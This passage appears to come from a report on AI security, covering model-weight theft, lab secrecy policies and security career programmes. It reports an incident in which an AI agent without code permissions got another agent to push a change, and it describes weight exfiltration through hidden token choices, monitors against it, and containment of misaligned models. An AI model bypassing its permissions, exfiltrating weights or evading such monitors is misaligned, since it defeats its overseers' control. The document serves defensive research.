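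The paper does not settle which field security belongs to. It distinguishes technical governance from AI safety and alignment on the grounds that technical governance does not aim directly at making AI systems safer, and it excludes work that does. But the introduction to its security section acknowledges that security is closer to AI safety than most of the catalogue, and that many of the section's topics would fit there too. A guide for readers directs people with backgrounds in machine learning theory, cybersecurity, and hardware or software engineering to the part on model theft, but not people in applied machine learning, a background many alignment researchers have.

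Their catalogue also helps to answer a possible defence of the earlier agendas, that agendas are for unsolved problems and keeping a file safe is a matter of applying known methods carefully. This is largely true of the measures RAND asks for at its lower levels, such as multifactor login, but not of protection against the most capable states.

Trusted execution environments are a good example of an unsolved problem. These are sealed-off parts of a processor meant to keep data secret even while it is in use, so a model could run without exposing its weights to the rest of the machine. They are common on ordinary processors, but when Reuel and colleagues wrote, they were still rare on the specialised chips that run large models and mostly could not protect a calculation spread over many chips. The new versions had received little independent testing, and tests of the older ones had found numerous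 potential weaknesses. Computer scientists can publish on questions like these, so the earlier agendas could have included them.

### Theft as misuse, and the model as an insider

Google DeepMind's agenda of the following year, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes four kinds of risk by what drives them. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the AI to do harm, against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI knowingly does something the developer did not intend. The agenda largely leaves aside the other two, which are honest mistakes by the AI and harms for which no single person or system is at fault.

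Shah and colleagues class the theft of model weights as misuse, a category that covers thieves as well as dishonest customers. Training the model to refuse, monitoring its use and restricting access are meant to stop people who come through the company's ordinary service, while security is meant to stop people from stealing the model. One aim of security is to limit how many people can reach the weights without anyone else's approval. Because researchers still have to do their work, Shah and colleagues propose building interfaces for the usual tasks of model development and then hardening them against attack.

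The agenda uses computer security again under misalignment, this time to protect people from the model. The first line of defence is to train an aligned model. The second is to limit the damage if that fails, by treating the AI as an "untrusted insider", as a bank might treat an employee who could be dishonest. The system gets only the access it needs, and its activity is monitored. This approach develops the idea of containers, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had suggested ten years earlier.

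The two uses of "security" overlap more than the headings suggest. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned AI that gets a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, which they count as both misuse and misalignment. Many measures would work against both a human thief and the model itself. For example, RAND's proposed cap on the data leaving the protected machines slows the copying of weights, whoever does it.

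Treating theft as misuse covers the harm a thief might do with the model on purpose. It is a worse fit for Ladish's worry that the thief might race ahead with the model and lose control of it. That would be a case of misalignment, since nobody would intend the disaster, but it would start with a theft. A researcher who read only the agenda's section on misalignment would probably not think of it.

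### "AI security" as a field of its own

Security specialists were writing their own agendas by July 2026, when *AI Security Priorities* appeared. Its authors come mainly from RAND and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and include Nevo and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which is known for its work on AI control. *AI Security Priorities* defines AI security as everything that arises where cybersecurity and AI meet, from guarding weights to containing AI agents that might turn against their operators.

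| Agenda | What it covers as security | Where weight theft falls |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | Manipulation by unauthorised parties; software flaws; AI for cyberdefence; containers | Not mentioned |
| Amodei and colleagues | Attacks on a legitimate system, as a related problem outside the paper's scope | Between "security" and "abuse", without a name |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Adversarial robustness; backdoors; AI for cyberdefence | One sentence on the need for secure computers |
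| Reuel and colleagues | Protection of data, chips, models and deployed systems | Its own heading, in a catalogue of governance problems |
| Shah and colleagues | Protection of the weights; restraints on an untrusted model | Under misuse |
| Gekker and colleagues | Everything where cybersecurity and AI meet | Among the top priorities |

To choose their priorities, Gekker and colleagues first interviewed five of the 30 experts they had invited and drew up a preliminary list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then met to add to the list and rate each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted how many groups were already working on it.

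Before averaging the ratings, they converted the marks 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of the guide the experts had used. A 5 counts ten times as much as a 4, so if ten people all rate a project 4, it scores 10, but if three of them change their mark to 5, it scores 37. The ranking therefore depends mostly on how many people thought a project was of the highest importance.

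A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first, with a score of 46.9. A system for the government to share threat intelligence with the labs was second, at 46.8, and rules for what AI agents may do in the outside world were third, at 46.0. These differences mean very little, because there were so few raters and they disagreed a good deal. Two technical ways of protecting weights also reached the top ten: hardware that keeps them hidden while in use, and a tamper-proof module to hold them.

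The second ranking is by cost-effectiveness, calculated as

cost-effectiveness = *I* / (*E* × (*N* + 1)),

where *I* is the average importance, *E* the average effort and *N* the number of existing projects. Adding 1 counts the proposed new project, and the formula assumes that all the projects contribute equally. By this measure the best thing to do was to set up a public collection of AI security resources, which scored 2.29 even though its importance, 8.75, was the lowest of the 20 projects with full published scores. The tamper-proof module scored 0.03 and the hardware that hides weights in use scored 0.02, the lowest of the 20. Experts thus thought the most direct technical protections for weights very important, but a newcomer with limited means could expect more from almost anything else on the list.

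Some authors have a financial interest in the results, which they disclose at length. Irregular sells security testing and audits to frontier labs and governments, and the agenda recommends standards for such testing and procedures for such audits. Two authors co-founded the company and hold shares in it, and its staff helped design the method. Another author co-founded a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and the agenda devotes a chapter to such monitoring. RAND gave the full disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias. The scores came from invited experts, though the organisers found them largely through their own professional networks. The conflict of interest matters most for the high rankings of security testing and audits, and does little to explain why a government deterrence strategy ranked first.

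Part of the agenda overlapped with alignment research. Two of the ten most important items were originally labelled "AI control": the rules for AI agents, and provable ways to stop an unaligned AI from taking particular actions, such as copying itself to outside computers. Amodei and colleagues had listed security as a field related to AI safety ten years earlier, but this group, made up largely of security specialists, treated the containment of misaligned AI as part of security itself.

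The vocabulary had not settled, however. "AI security" could still mean either protecting AI systems from hackers or the effects of AI on national security, and "control" and "alignment" were no clearer. A funder who paid for "AI security" might get a more robust image classifier or a better-guarded data centre. Clarifying the terms ranked ninth in cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues propose a shared glossary and workshops for researchers from security, safety and alignment, but add that some of the differences reflect real disagreements that a glossary will not resolve.

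## Open publication and secrecy in machine learning and AI safety circles

For most of the 2010s, machine learning researchers published almost everything they discovered, even at large companies, so there seemed to be little to steal. A few AI safety organisations began withholding work in 2018, but they thought much more about what to publish than about how to protect what they withheld.

### A field that gave its work away

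In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it on preprint servers, where anyone can read a paper before a journal has reviewed it. He wrote that they sometimes released the code too, and that all four companies gave away software for building machine learning systems. He also noted that people who changed jobs took ideas with them.

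Openness helped companies to recruit. Researchers prefer employers who let them publish, partly because publications build their reputation with colleagues and future employers. Bostrom thought this probably mattered most to the most capable young researchers, who have more to gain from showing what they can do. A security manager who wanted to restrict what researchers shared would have been asking the company to put off people it was trying to hire. A company could also profit from giving ideas away if they raised the value of something else it sold.

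Bostrom also argued that if everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. An intruder cannot copy a data centre but can copy the weights produced there, and weights became more tempting targets as models grew more expensive and more general. Bostrom's list of things a developer might be open about included source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, but not weights.

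### Bostrom's worry about races

Bostrom was mainly interested in the long term, particularly in whether openness would make a very advanced AI harder to control. He thought it could, because sharing code and methods brings competitors closer together. Suppose the leading developer has a working system but needs six more months to build and test the controls for it. It can wait if its rivals are years behind, but if many of them are only weeks behind, waiting lets someone less careful take the lead. The more rivals there are, the more likely one is to go ahead without adequate safeguards. A safety measure that makes a system a hundred times slower causes the same problem.

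But openness lets outsiders find mistakes. Bostrom suggested that developers can fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on its abilities. Outside criticism may therefore help safety more than it speeds up progress. Openness also makes it less likely that one small group will monopolise the benefits of AI, which was one of the stated motives for founding OpenAI. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna 2016), written when an earlier version of Bostrom's paper was circulating, noted that people in AI safety disagreed about how to weigh the arguments for and against openness.

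Bostrom concluded that developers should share their safety techniques and goals, but that sharing code and scientific insights could be dangerous late in a race. He proposed no rule for withholding anything. He thought early openness might do little harm, since early discoveries would have spread anyway by the time they mattered, and a project might start open and become closed later.

An open lab that later wants to keep its research secret has to do more than stop publishing. If it has spent years hiring people who like to share, and has let them store and send files as they please, it would have to change its computer systems, its habits and perhaps some of its staff. These changes will not be ready in time unless someone starts on them while the lab is still open.

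### GPT-2 and staged release

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future, while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. The charter did not itself withhold any research, and it contained no test for what was too dangerous to publish.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI released a paper and a much smaller model but withheld the full weights, the training data and the training code, because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. It called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew that some researchers could build their own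 copy, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion.

OpenAI then released progressively larger versions of the model. The first had 124 million weights, and versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August. Selected partners could study the bigger versions before the public got them. Before each release, OpenAI considered how easily people could use the model to write convincing text, whether there was evidence of misuse, and how soon others would have something similar.

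By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Two master's students with no experience of language modelling reproduced many of the results and released their model. They argued in *OpenGPT-2* that a great many people could do the same, and that such models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI cooperated by adopting staged releases of their own. OpenAI found it hard to discuss unreleased work with other labs, because this meant talking candidly about proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to approach.

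OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model nine months after announcing it. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people gave text from the largest version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than 6.72 for the version already public. Another partner showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, but *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI conceded that it could not know about every threat.

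People argued from the first day about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended it, on the grounds that AI research could continue safely only if researchers considered how people might misuse their models. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out the case for release, which it said had received too little careful attention, but took no position on whether OpenAI should have released the model. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could by then train a model of that class for about $20. In the essay Willison was discussing, Jack Clark, who had worked at OpenAI in 2019, compared the episode to a financial trade, in which someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

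GPT-2 did little to test whether OpenAI could keep a secret, because anyone who badly wanted the withheld model could build another, which was probably easier than breaking into OpenAI. In its announcements, OpenAI explained at length who should get the model and when, but not how it protected the copies it was holding back.

Staged release depends on keeping the weights from leaking. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) cites this as evidence that developers who release in stages must also prevent leaks. Meta had the same problem in 2023, when someone leaked the weights of its Llama model.

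### MIRI stops publishing by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, went further than OpenAI. Its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) announced that most results would stay internal unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI would not describe the technical details of its new work, which included looking for an alternative to the usual way of training neural networks, one that would be easier to understand and align.

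MIRI worried that ideas about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. It explained that it could not tell in advance which ideas would, because a new theory of alignment might turn out to be like interval arithmetic or like probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. It makes errors easier to control but does not make calculations faster, so publishing it could not speed up AI. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but researchers relied on it to develop the methods that can.

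Secrecy was also meant to help MIRI's researchers think. Some had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet worked out. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone understood that nothing said would be shared outside. The new policy let researchers discuss an idea freely inside MIRI and consider its danger only before sharing it widely, but it cut outsiders off from the discussion.

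MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. It would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, get less feedback from outside, and give donors less to judge it by. Other people might waste time rediscovering its results. MIRI still recruited, and its *2018 in review* (2019) reported three new research staff, with more expected. In 2024, however, MIRI turned from technical research towards policy and public outreach. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether secrecy had held the research back, because they have not seen most of it.

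### Conjecture's access lists

Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) was more detailed. Conjecture, an alignment start-up, was concerned about anything that would help others build powerful AI sooner, such as code, techniques and theories for training networks faster. The policy barred staff from even revealing that the company was interested in a published technique of this kind, since that might draw attention to the technique.

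Conjecture sorted projects into secret, private and public. A secret project had a written list of everyone who knew about it, and members could discuss it only with people on the list. Private information could be shared with a group, such as the staff of another organisation. The chief executive served as "infohazard coordinator" and had access to everything. The coordinator and every member had to agree before a secret project could become private. Making a private project public also required the agreement of a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Employees signed non-disclosure agreements, and anyone who deliberately broke the policy would lose their job.

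Conjecture posted a version of its *Internal Infohazard Policy* online along with the reasoning behind it, which included a calculation much like Nevo's. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them do is about 74%. With 95% each, it falls to 21%, and with 90% to 4%. Conjecture concluded that anything it told the whole company would leak.

Conjecture designed its policy mainly to prevent accidental leaks, and said it was not meant to be "spy-resistant". It left information security to later policies, and omitted its existing measures from the published text for security reasons. Conjecture hoped that other organisations would improve on the policy. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well it worked, because they cannot tell whether a secret was kept or leaked unnoticed.

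### Discretion and need-to-know

An information hazard is true information whose spread could cause harm. One way to handle such information is to have each person judge what to share and with whom. Nonlinear's *We summarized the top info hazard articles* was a resource for making these judgments. Nonlinear, which helped start projects meant to benefit the long-term future, collected the main articles on the subject for its own use and then shared its summaries. It estimated that people could learn the most important considerations in one to four hours of reading.

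Under a need-to-know rule, people may see only the information that the organisation decides their task requires. The organisation keeps lists of who has access and logs of who has used it, vets people before adding them to a list, and punishes those who break the rules. Conjecture's policy included the lists and the penalties, and its motto was "need to know".

Suppose a researcher finds a method that halves the cost of training a model. She works in an office that several AI safety organisations share, and over lunch a friend from another organisation asks what she is working on.

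If she relies on discretion, she judges how dangerous the method is and whether her friend is trustworthy. She may well explain it to him, since he works on alignment and might improve it. He then has to make the same judgement about his own friends, knowing less about the method than she does. If everyone who hears of it tells two people they trust, 30 people (2 + 4 + 8 + 16) know after four rounds, and Conjecture's calculation applies to them. Each of them may have acted sensibly, but nobody knows who the 30 are. If a careless company starts using the method, nobody can find out how the company learned of it.

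Under need-to-know, a researcher who trusts a friend still tells him that she can't discuss her project if he is not on its list. If she thinks he could help, Conjecture's rules require her to ask the project leader and give the other members a chance to object, and the coordinator can still refuse. The organisation vets him before letting him in. Only project members can open the folder containing her notes, and a log records each time someone does. If the method leaks, investigators can start with a short list of names.

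The second approach is slower, and the friend might have known of a flaw in the method that she had missed. It also does little against a hacker unless the organisation enforces its list with encryption and access controls. But it protects much better against someone who makes friends to learn secrets, because discretion depends on judging people correctly and a competent spy will seem trustworthy.

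### Trust in a small field

Many people in AI safety belonged to two overlapping communities: effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and rationalists, who gathered around the online forum LessWrong. They discussed their research on the same few forums and at the same conferences. Conjecture had to remind its staff that LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, the Effective Altruism Forum and the open channels of a popular chat server counted as public.

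Conjecture admitted that the groups entitled to private information could have vague boundaries, because it could not keep track of every conversation. It relied instead on the permanent damage that leaking an agreed secret would do to a person's reputation, and thought this was enough for the time being because alignment was such a small field. Eight named outside researchers had commented on the policy. Four of them, including Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, were also Conjecture's initial suggestions for the outsiders who would approve publication.

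According to notes that accompanied the policy, most of Conjecture's employees socialized mainly with colleagues, and much of their conversation was about projects and ideas. The notes warned that secrecy could leave people stressed or isolated, which would make them more likely to let something slip. Conjecture considered giving those on secret projects someone to confide in who knew only the outline of the work.

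Informal pressure sometimes kept work private. In 2019 one person who had made a copy of GPT-2 decided not to release it after hearing from others in the field. In an online discussion afterwards, some people wondered whether he had been persuaded by the arguments or by the friendliness and reputation of the people making them.

Concern for reputation restrains people who want to stay in the field, but it has much less effect on someone who is leaving and none on an agent who joined under false pretences. Relying on reputation can also make security measures seem unfriendly, because asking a colleague for a background check suggests distrust. None of these accounts shows that anyone used the community's openness to steal something. They come from organisations that worried about secrecy more than most, so habits elsewhere were probably looser.

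### What secrecy costs

Outside researchers can't test a model without access to it. In a staged release, the developer chooses who gets the model early, so outside auditors might fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposes that a neutral board choose the auditors.

Secrecy also makes replication harder. If a lab reports that its new training method makes models more honest but keeps the method and the model secret, other people can't check whether the claim is true or whether the method works on their own models. This is a particular problem in safety, where a lab gets fewer clear signs that it is wrong and is therefore more prone to the self-deception Bostrom describes.

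Secrecy can also hide a danger from the people most likely to object. Under Conjecture's policy, staff who did not need to know about secret projects would ideally not even know how many there were, so they could hardly argue against a reckless one. A member of the project could complain to its leader or the coordinator, but telling a regulator or an outside expert would break the rules, and the coordinator would decide whether the leak was deliberate. Conjecture promised not to dismiss anyone for raising a concern in good faith, except after a particularly serious leak. Another executive would take over if the coordinator was suspected of leaking, but Conjecture made no similar provision for a coordinator running a dangerous project.

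Organisations may also withhold things that have little to do with security. From its founding, OpenAI told the US tax authorities that anyone could see its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules. When WIRED asked for them, the company supplied only a narrow financial statement and said its policy had changed, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI quietly scrapped a promise to disclose key documents to the public*. The public can use a conflict-of-interest policy to judge a company's leaders, and such a policy contains nothing that would help a thief build a model.

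These costs are a good reason for labs to be careful about what they keep secret. They are a weaker argument against protecting weights, because a lab can keep its weights secret and still publish its safety methods, test results and rules for employees who want to report a danger. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good as long as it did not reveal too much else. The hard cases are methods that improve both safety and capability, and research that needs direct access to the weights.

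### What labs held back in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the frontier labs kept the weights of their most capable models private but still released those of some others. OpenAI, for instance, released gpt-oss that year but kept o3 closed. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Our principles* that the worry about releasing GPT-2's weights had been "misplaced", though it had led the company to "iterative deployment". This means releasing increasingly capable systems step by step so that society can adapt, which a lab can do without publishing any weights.

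Training methods were also becoming secrets. In July 2026, RAND extended its security levels to algorithmic insights, asking labs to guard the kind of knowledge their researchers had presented at conferences ten years earlier. Keeping this knowledge secret conflicts with a career built on publishing more than protecting model weights does, because few researchers expected to publish weights.

Safety researchers outside the labs have largely studied open models in place of closed ones, as Hossain and colleagues did in their tampering tests. Such experiments can show that a type of safeguard is weak, but they cannot find a hidden fault in a particular closed model. A lab could let outsiders use the kind of hardened interface that Google DeepMind proposed for model development in its 2025 agenda, though it would have to vet each new user.

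## Why AI safety career programmes produced few security experts

In February 2018 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time information security expert. This person would assess which protective measures were feasible, help the organisations it funded to adopt them, and build up a field of security specialists who cared about catastrophic risks. In 2019 the job was still vacant. Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, explained why, drawing on their experience as members of its staff. (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk.)

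Good security people could choose their employer, and had offers to run large teams on interesting projects for six- to seven-figure pay. The job at Open Philanthropy did not match any recognised post, such as chief information security officer, and would bring little prestige in the profession. Open Philanthropy also knew few people in security, so it had trouble judging candidates. It was wary of hiring the wrong person, because that person would learn sensitive information and the weak points of several organisations. And because it was a funder, its grantees might feel obliged to work with whoever it hired, despite misgivings.

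In the 80,000 Hours collection of interviews, Holden Karnofsky said he had never seen a hiring nightmare like security hiring. He once asked a security professional to look out for suitable candidates. The professional laughed and said that everyone asked for that, and that the good people already had well-paid jobs where they barely had to work.

As far as Zabel and Muehlhauser knew, people who had studied AI strategy for several years commonly agreed that theft mattered. The field still had almost nobody to act on that concern.

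### The forecasts of 2019

Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that work on catastrophic risks then needed about 3 to 15 people with substantial security experience, mostly for AI. They thought demand would more likely than not pass 25 people within ten years. They also thought it at least plausible that demand would pass 75 if AI projects grew and attacks on them became much more intense and sophisticated.

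The ten years run until 2029, but one company probably passed the 25 on its own in half that time. Ladish said in his February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that he and Ben Mann had been Anthropic's whole security team in 2022, both part-time. He said the team had since grown to a few dozen people and that Anthropic planned to double it soon, but he had left in 2022 and gave these later figures as an outsider.

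In March 2025, 91 of the 825 vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board were in information security, about 11%. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, lists jobs it thinks could do a lot of good, and some have nothing to do with AI. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, which covers three years of the board's AI safety postings, also concluded that security was a very important skill at AI labs.

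These figures are not directly comparable with the forecast, because Zabel and Muehlhauser counted jobs focused on reducing catastrophic risks, whereas a company's security team also protects customer data and payroll. But even if we discount the figures heavily, the forecast looks low. If five labs followed RAND's advice for SL4 and each employed about 100 security people, they would need about 500 in total.

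### Calls for more specialists

Readers of the 2019 post could fill in a form to hear about jobs or, from that December, join a Facebook group. In 2022 Ladish and Lennart Heim, who worked on AI governance, wrote a post about the problems that information security might help solve. Ladish was also trying, with a little help, to bring more people into the field, and he remembered this as a nervous time.

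80,000 Hours gave the subject much more publicity in April 2023, when it published *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths*. It ranked information security among the best careers it had researched. People at AI labs had often told the organisation that security jobs were very important and hard to fill. 80,000 Hours added that anyone who trained in security and then failed to find a high-impact job would still have skills that other employers wanted.

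More people did become interested. Ladish reported that about 100 people had attended a gathering at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, and that Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, had run a reading group to train security engineers. There was also a book club for people who wanted to move into the field.

Security is an established profession, so it isn't obvious why the labs needed altruists. Jarrah Bloomfield, who wrote the 80,000 Hours career review, argued that standard security advice exists to protect profits and satisfy regulators, so someone who understands an organisation's purpose can do the job better. A reader of the review found this surprising and asked why such organisations could not simply explain their concerns to a contractor.

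Someone replied with two cases. In one, a company with altruistic goals hired security contractors and explained those goals clearly. The contractors still wrote policies for a business that needed to reassure its buyers, and warned staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale. In the other, the head of security at a large technology company heard about the damage that stolen AI could do to the world and recommended that AI labs buy cyber insurance, which would have compensated only the labs.

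The sceptical reader took this as an argument for a consultancy that would brief ordinary contractors and need only a few people with both kinds of knowledge. That might work for installing a security product, but it would work less well for deciding which attackers to worry about, because many security professionals explicitly do not try to keep out state attackers, as the person who gave the examples pointed out.

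The people who made these calls could offer advice, introductions and reading material. AI safety training programmes had teachers, offices and stipends, but they taught subjects other than security.

### How the standard fellowship chooses people

Many newcomers to AI safety start with an introductory course, such as one of BlueDot Impact's online courses. Some go on to ARENA, a technical course in London, or to MATS, a research fellowship based in Berkeley.

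ARENA's seventh course, in January and February 2026, had about 370 applicants and 29 participants. It began with an optional week on neural networks. Participants then spent a week each on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and testing language models, followed by a week on their own project. ARENA chose people mainly for their programming ability and how likely they were to work on AI safety afterwards, and it advertised mostly where people already knew the subject. Seven participants were software engineers, seven were current or recent doctoral students, and one worked in cybersecurity.

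By 2026 MATS was taking about 120 fellows at a time, with about 100 mentors. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of its applicants and former fellows, gives the formula that MATS used in summer 2026 to rank applicants for experimental research:

score = 0.50*R* + 0.35*T* + 0.15*S*, where *T* = 0.50*M* + 0.30*E* + 0.20*Q*.

Here *R* stands for research skills, *T* for technical ability and *S* for soft skills. Technical ability combines machine learning (*M*), software engineering (*E*) and mathematics (*Q*). Research skills count for 50% of the total score, machine learning for 17.5% and software engineering for 10.5%. The formula has no term for security. An engineer with full marks for software engineering and soft skills and zero for everything else would get 25.5% of the maximum. A real engineer would score higher, and the fellowship had a separate track for computing infrastructure.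 But an applicant with ten years of security work at a bank would have started well behind a doctoral student with two papers.

Earlier rounds of MATS had no central scoring, and each mentor's stream reviewed its own applicants. Mentors naturally want help with the research they already do. According to MATS's retrospective on winter 2023–24, 52% of fellows' presentations featured interpretability.

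The same retrospective shows what the fellowship hoped to produce. Mentors judged that 77% of the 56 fellows they assessed could be first author of a paper at a top conference, 41% could get an offer from a lab's safety team, and 16% could found a research organisation. These are sensible goals for a programme that trains researchers, but someone who had spent five years keeping intruders out of a lab would not have met any of them.

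### Learning on live systems

Security engineers mostly learn at work. A degree in computing helps, but many people enter through a help desk or a junior software job. Bloomfield advised beginners to spend their first few years at an organisation with mature security, where they could see good practice, learn what gets in its way, and ask experienced colleagues for help. Small organisations with an important mission often cannot provide this.

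Nova DasSarma of Anthropic, another guest in the 80,000 Hours collection, recommended practising on "capture the flag" puzzles, which are systems built for people to break into. She warned that it is much easier to read about a technique and think it makes sense than to put it into practice. She thought beginners would get more mentoring at a company like Google, where others have already solved many of the hard problems, but would build more from scratch at a start-up.

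If a lab wants to cut the number of people who can read its weights from 200 to 40, an engineer has to find every account with access, including those used by automated programs that move files between machines. One may belong to someone who left last year. She asks each research team what access it needs, and some exaggerate. She builds a tool for those who will lose direct access, then removes permissions in an order that doesn't interrupt a training run. She checks the logs for weeks afterwards, because annoyed colleagues find ways around new rules. Much of the work is persuasion, and Bloomfield thought communication skills could matter as much as the technical details.

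A visiting fellow could not practise most of this, because it requires privileged access to the system the lab is trying to protect. As Nevo calculated, each extra person with access raises the risk of a leak. A lab that gave a new group of visitors this access every ten weeks would weaken its own security.

Some lessons also come only from things going wrong. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton describes an AI agent that Anthropic used to investigate alerts. The agent could read logs, write documents and post messages, but it had no permission to change the company's software. After an upgrade to its underlying model, the agent, on its own initiative, asked another AI agent that could write code to push through a fix. A human reviewer caught the change. Clinton concluded that teams setting an agent's permissions have to consider the other agents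 it can reach. A researcher might have thought of this in advance, but Clinton's experienced team learned it from the incident.

A fellowship cannot show a future employer much of this either. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025. Some said that three-month projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. The people who build safety measures into products at frontier labs need skills that usually take years in industry to acquire, and nobody outside a lab can study the work. The interviews were about AI safety rather than security, and MATS presents them as impressions. If anything, the problem should be worse in security, where outsiders see even less of the work.

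### What ten weeks can supply

A short fellowship does suit problems that someone can study on public models or on a bench. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) addresses one such problem. The team included MATS researchers and Keri Warr, a security engineer at Anthropic.

An attacker who has taken over one of the servers that answer customers' questions could leak the model's weights through the answers. The lab cannot simply cut the server off, because it has to send text out. At many points in an answer, several next words would be plausible, and the attacker can choose among them to spell out the weights in a hidden code while the customer sees an ordinary answer.

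The defence works because the server's seemingly random choices are determined by the prompt, the weights and a number called a seed. A trusted second computer can run the same prompt with the same seed and check whether it gets the same words. Tiny rounding differences sometimes change the result even when nobody has tampered with the server, so an attacker can disguise some stolen data as rounding error. Rinberg and colleagues measured how much data could escape this way. For a model with 30 billion weights, they calculated that their method would slow a theft by a factor of at least 200. With the same slowdown, a thief who could otherwise copy a one-terabyte model in about a day would need more than 200 days.

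In a follow-up, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, dealt with the question of when to raise the alarm. An alarm that reacts to single words will sooner or later go off on an honest server. They therefore made the monitor collect evidence over many answers. Let *A* be 1 if an answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it does not, and let *q* be a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

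1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*),

where *λ* depends only on earlier answers. If *q* is 0.2 and *λ* is 1, for example, a suspicious answer multiplies the evidence by 1.8 and an innocent one by 0.8. On an honest server these average out to no growth (0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1), whereas ten suspicious answers in a row take the evidence past 200, the level at which the alarm goes off.

A theorem from 1939 implies that evidence of this kind has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200 on an honest server, however long the monitor runs. Allowing another 0.5% for a bad estimate of *q* brings the total risk to 1%. The actual monitor averages seven such measures, each with a different definition of "suspicious". The guarantee holds only while the mix of prompts and the software stay the same as when the team measured *q*.

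The team simulated attacks on four public models. The monitor always caught an attacker who did not know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and it never flagged an honest server. An alarm based on the earlier method, set to go off at the first word it classed as dangerous, missed this attack and flagged every honest server. An attacker who knew the seed was harder to catch. On one model, the new monitor failed to detect this attacker within the 250 answers allowed, at any leakage rate the team tried. Such leaks might be too slow to steal a whole model, but they would be enough to steal a password.

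This is useful security research, and the teams didn't need access to a lab's live systems or years of operational experience, although they had help from someone who had both. Applicants to Warr's own stream at MATS are asked for at least some experience in each of software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. A lab would still have to install the monitor, keep it accurate as the software changes, and decide who responds when it raises an alert.

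Threat modelling, or working out who might attack a system and how, also suits a short course. So does research on "side channels", the unintended signals that hardware gives off through its power supply or cooling. Fellows can study side channels on laboratory equipment.

### Programmes that taught security

From 2025, several programmes tried to connect AI safety and information security. They include two courses by AI Security Bootcamp, the four-month *Heron AI Security Fellowship*, a free course from the AI Security Forum and a new MATS track, described in *Systems Security*.

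| Programme | Length | Intended participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Bootcamp, London, August 2025 | 4 weeks | AI safety researchers and engineers |
| AI Security Bootcamp, Singapore, April 2026 | 7 days | 10 to 12 experienced security professionals |
| Heron AI Security Fellowship | 4 months, remote | Experienced cybersecurity professionals |
| AI Security Forum's Cybersecurity Bootcamp | 2 to 6 weeks | People moving into AI security; no security background needed |
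| MATS Systems Security, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | People with "real depth in systems or security work" |

AI Security Bootcamp first taught security to AI safety people in London, then taught AI to security people in Singapore in a quarter of the time. The curriculum covered topics from attacks on models to the protection of weights, graphics processors and data centres, and participants could study the basics of AI beforehand. The programme lead, Pranav Gade, had earlier helped to remove the safety training from Llama 2.

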